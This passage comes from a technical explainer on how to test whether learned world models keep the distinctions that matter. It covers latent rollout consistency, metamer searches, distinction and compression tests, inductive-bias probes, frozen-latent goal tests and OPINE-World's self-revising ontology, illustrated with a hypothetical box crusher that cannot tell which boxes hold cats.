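The sums run over recordings, and z̄ is the average encoding at step H. A perfect model scores 100%, and a model that always predicts z̄ scores 0%.

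Scoring a model's predictions at increasing horizons needs no labels, and it can reveal that the model represents situations with different futures as the same. Suppose a latent state records a ball's position but not its direction. Starting positions have a variance of 100, and each ball is equally likely to move left or right, keeping its direction and moving one unit per step. The best prediction is that the ball stays where it started, which is wrong by H units after H steps. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − H²/(100 + H²), or 99% after one step, 50% after ten and 10% after thirty.

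LRC can't reveal a missing quantity that never affects anything the latent state records. The box crusher, for example, could predict its latent states perfectly without recording cats. LRC can also miss an exclusion. Suppose the two matching valves from the earlier plant take a new random position every hour. The best single prediction for each valve is 0.5, so a model that can represent that the valves match gets the same score as one that can't.

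### High reward without accurate dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the world models DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and its own future latent states without reconstructing images. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole by moving a cart, and reach a target with a two-jointed arm. They trained each model with four random seeds on each task, once from images and once from the simulator's state variables.

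TD-MPC2 sometimes earned a high reward without learning faithful dynamics. On the cart task, its LRC after ten steps was 97.4% when it received state variables and 29.6% when it received images, but it earned a high reward either way. A larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks showed the same pattern, even though it received state variables. Across those tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. On several walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero.

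The policy and value networks may make up for the poor dynamics, since they can contain information about the environment, as P-learning showed for other agents. To test this, the researchers removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads and planned with its frozen latent dynamics alone. A probe translated each predicted latent state into physical quantities, and the planner chose actions that brought those quantities close to the goal. With state variables, planning still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the two swing-up tasks. With images, it scored about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart. Both versions still solved the arm task, where looking one step ahead is enough.

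Velocity was part of the problem, as it was for the LeWM models described earlier. When the researchers supplied the true velocities at the start of each prediction, TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from images rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. LeWM also improved, but DreamerV3 did not.

Another experiment isolated a bias by training LeWM on the cart's state variables after scrambling them with an invertible function, which preserved all the information. The model solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

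The paper concludes that none of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. This is true by the strict definition, but LeWM came close when it was given state variables. It solved the cart task, where its LRC was 99.9% after 30 steps. The evidence against the models that learned from images is much stronger. All the environments were deterministic. The random actions in the test recordings could have led to unfamiliar states, but the researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the test on each model's own behaviour.

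### Metamers

Another way to find merging is to search for two different inputs with the same latent state. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. *MAME* (2025) gives the original example of lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people. For a neural network, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) defines a metamer as an input that differs from a reference image but produces the same activations at a chosen layer.

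The search usually starts from a random image x′ and adjusts its pixels to reduce

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖²

where x is the reference image and φ is the network up to that layer. If the difference gets close to zero while the images still look unlike each other, the layer has merged them. The two pairs of cups whose positions both averaged 5 were metamers for a slot.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues applied this method to more than a dozen image networks in 2023 and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 classes. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could interpret some of the images matched to early layers. Images matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Training the networks to resist adversarial images improved recognition most, but didn't fully solve the problem.

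These pairs are direct evidence of merging, but a robot will never encounter most of them. A search over pixels finds the changes that affect the encoder's output least, and adding or removing a cat is unlikely to be one of them. To test whether the encoder distinguishes boxes with cats from boxes without them, an engineer could render both in a simulator and search over lighting and camera angle for a pair that the encoder merges. Mootz and colleagues ran a similar test for the position of a block, using 600 pairs of mazes.

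If the search finds no match, the encoder may separate the two situations, or the search may have got stuck. Metamers test only the encoder, so they also can't reveal an exclusion in the dynamics.

### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test a model using only its outputs. They consider worlds with finitely many states and rules that determine which moves are legal in each state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, implies that for any two distinct states in the smallest description of such a world, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not from the other.

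That sequence may be long, so checking single moves can be misleading. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 still predicts only legal moves in more than 99% of states.

The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model distinguishes the continuations possible after each. A failure means that the model treats different states as the same. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A failure means that the model treats one state as two, which can also undermine a goal. For example, a rule about a street corner might work only when a taxi arrives from the north.

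Vafa and colleagues trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first model found valid routes for 99% of new trips. That fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% of trips with half its turns replaced, despite its mediocre compression score. Merging different corners seems to have done more harm here than failing to recognise the same corner when it was reached by different routes, though three models are too few to be sure.

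The tests depend on a threshold, because a language model gives every continuation some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid the threshold by searching for outright errors. They trained 24 chess models on lists of moves and had an adversary play against each one. On each turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

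Every model eventually made illegal moves, although by the usual measure those trained on the larger datasets did very well, playing legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on test games. The adversary forced one of these, trained on ten million random games, into an illegal move in 97% of games. The rate was 17% when White played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in fewer than 40% of games, but this rose to 86% when each side began with 30 random moves.

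A model can make an illegal move without having merged two boards. Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board from the last layer, and had another adversary choose moves that increased the probe's error. About 81% of the illegal moves that the human-games model made against this adversary were also illegal on the board the probe had read. The latent state evidently contained the information needed to rule out those moves, but the part of the model that chose the move didn't use it.

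### What a model learns from a few examples

A later test, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), measures a model's inductive bias. It gives each state of a game a random label, 0 or 1, trains the model further on a small set of labelled histories, and checks how the model labels other histories. The process is repeated with new random labels. A model with the right ontology should give the same label to histories that lead to the same state, but should not consistently do so for histories that lead to different states.

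Researchers tested how well models separate different boards in the game Othello, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.62, while the same kind of network without that training scored 0.84. The other four architectures also scored lower with the training than without it. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

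The network resembles a model that keeps only what predicts reward, because it had learned to distinguish boards mainly where its training task required it. But the test retrains the whole network, so a low score doesn't show that the information is gone. Models that scored higher on the test were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which colour had more pieces.

Their best-known example is a model of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational force, its force predictions did not follow Newton's law. A program that searched for a formula to fit these predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.

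That result may partly reflect missing information. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but heavy and light planets follow nearly the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone reveal little about the mass. The Othello result doesn't have this problem, because the moves determine the board position.

### Trying a new goal on a frozen latent state

If the concern is whether people can give a system a new goal, the most direct test is to try one. An engineer freezes the encoder, trains a new policy on its latent states, and trains another on the raw observations, using the same examples and reward. The results for the box crusher would suggest different faults:

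| Earned per box from latent states | Earned per box from raw observations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | The latent state records cats |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | The encoder has dropped the cats, or the first learner was too weak |
| 0.95, but only after many more examples | 0.95 | The latent state records cats in an awkward form |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | The sensors miss the cats, or both learners were too weak |

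Without this comparison, an engineer who saw a result of 0.45 might retrain the encoder when the machine needed a microphone. Mootz and colleagues made almost the same comparison. They trained a separate encoder on their mazes, which showed that the problem was in the world model's encoder and not the camera.

The share of test boxes that hold cats also affects how easily the test reveals a missing distinction. If only one box in 1,000 holds a cat, crushing every box earns an average of 0.989 and sparing the cats earns 0.999, a difference that is easy to miss. If half the boxes hold cats, the machine that can't tell which ones do can earn at most 0, by leaving every box alone, while the machine that can tell earns 0.5.

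A new policy that reads the latent state directly can hide an exclusion. In the valve example, the policy could easily learn whether the valves agree, even though the model's own predictions treat them as independent. To find that fault, the engineer has to use the model's own dynamics to plan for the new goal. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the model's dynamics when they removed TD-MPC2's heads, but only on the original tasks, so their experiment doesn't show how well the latent states would support a different goal.

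### How OPINE-World revises its own ontology

All these tests are run from outside the system. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that revises its ontology as it plays, and tests it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. A language model writes a Python program that lists the objects in each frame, assigns them types, and predicts the effect of every action. The system replays the recorded moves through it, and the language model revises the program when a prediction fails.

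The system also counts the outcomes of each combination of object type, action and surroundings. The games are deterministic, so if the same combination has led to two different outcomes, it probably covers situations that differ in some way the program doesn't represent.

In the paper's example, a player told to move right has moved six times and stayed put four times. The system adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12, and measures the uncertainty as

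−(7/12) log₂(7/12) − (5/12) log₂(5/12) = 0.98 bits

The system then tries splitting the record by whether there is a wall to the right. All six successful moves had a clear path, and all four failures had a wall. The uncertainty is 0.54 bits in the first group and 0.65 bits in the second, which gives an average of 0.59 bits when weighted by group size. This is 0.39 bits lower than before the split. The system requires a reduction of only 0.05 bits, so it can add "wall to the right" to its description of the surroundings.

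A wrong object type can produce the same record. Suppose the program gives movable blocks and fixed walls the single type "square". Of ten squares pushed, six move and four stay in place, and nothing in their surroundings explains the difference. The program needs to split the type so that blocks and walls have separate rules. The counts alone don't show whether to split a type or make a different repair. The system tests candidate distinctions, and the language model rewrites the program until it reproduces the recorded moves.

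With OPINE-World, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.5% to 84.3%. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 of the 25 games, and GPT-5.5 completed 21.

Without the record of uncertain effects, the score with Opus fell to 58.2%, and the system completed 12 games. In nine games where removing the record made a difference, the full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced system 449. Both modelled more than 96% of the effects they discovered, so the reduced system did worse mainly because it discovered too few. Exploring random objects 10% of the time did even worse.

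Types can also do harm if the system settles on them too early. In one game, Courtis and colleagues required the program to keep separate rules for each type. It predicted 64% of unseen moves correctly, compared with 84% for the more flexible program, though the results varied widely over five runs. They found that wrong types adopted early were very hard to repair.

The same kind of record would help with the box crusher. Its learned average hides the occasional −10, but mixed outcomes from a single latent state would suggest that the boxes differ, even if nobody has thought of cats. However, the bad outcomes could be due to chance in a world with real randomness, and the machine would have to crush at least one cat to get the evidence.

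### What has to come first

Each test depends on something that someone has to name, sample or come across first:

| Test | What it needs | When it would miss the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled boxes | Nobody labelled cats |
| Latent rollout consistency | Recordings of what actions do | Cats don't affect anything the latent state records |
| Metamer search | A way to vary the input | The search varies the tape and lighting but not the contents |
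| Tests of distinction and inductive bias | A list of true states | The list doesn't mention cats |
| New goal on a frozen latent state | A goal and examples | None of the goals depends on cats |
| Record of mixed effects | Outcomes of actions | The machine hasn't yet crushed a cat |

Collecting more data is a slow way to cover rare cases. If one box in 1,000 holds a cat, a random sample of 1,000 boxes has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 3,000 boxes to reduce that to 5%. A deliberate search can do better, as it did in chess, but the chess adversary had a complete set of rules for recognising illegal moves, and nobody has such rules for what a robot should notice in a house.

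One way to find distinctions that nobody has named is to look for pairs of inputs that one encoder merges and another separates. A person would then have to examine only those pairs and judge which differences matter. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* offers some support for this approach. It reports that images matched to several networks at once are easier for people to recognise, which suggests that each network discards some things that others keep. The comparison would still miss any distinction that both encoders discard or that is absent from their inputs, such as what is inside a closed box when the inputs show only the outside.
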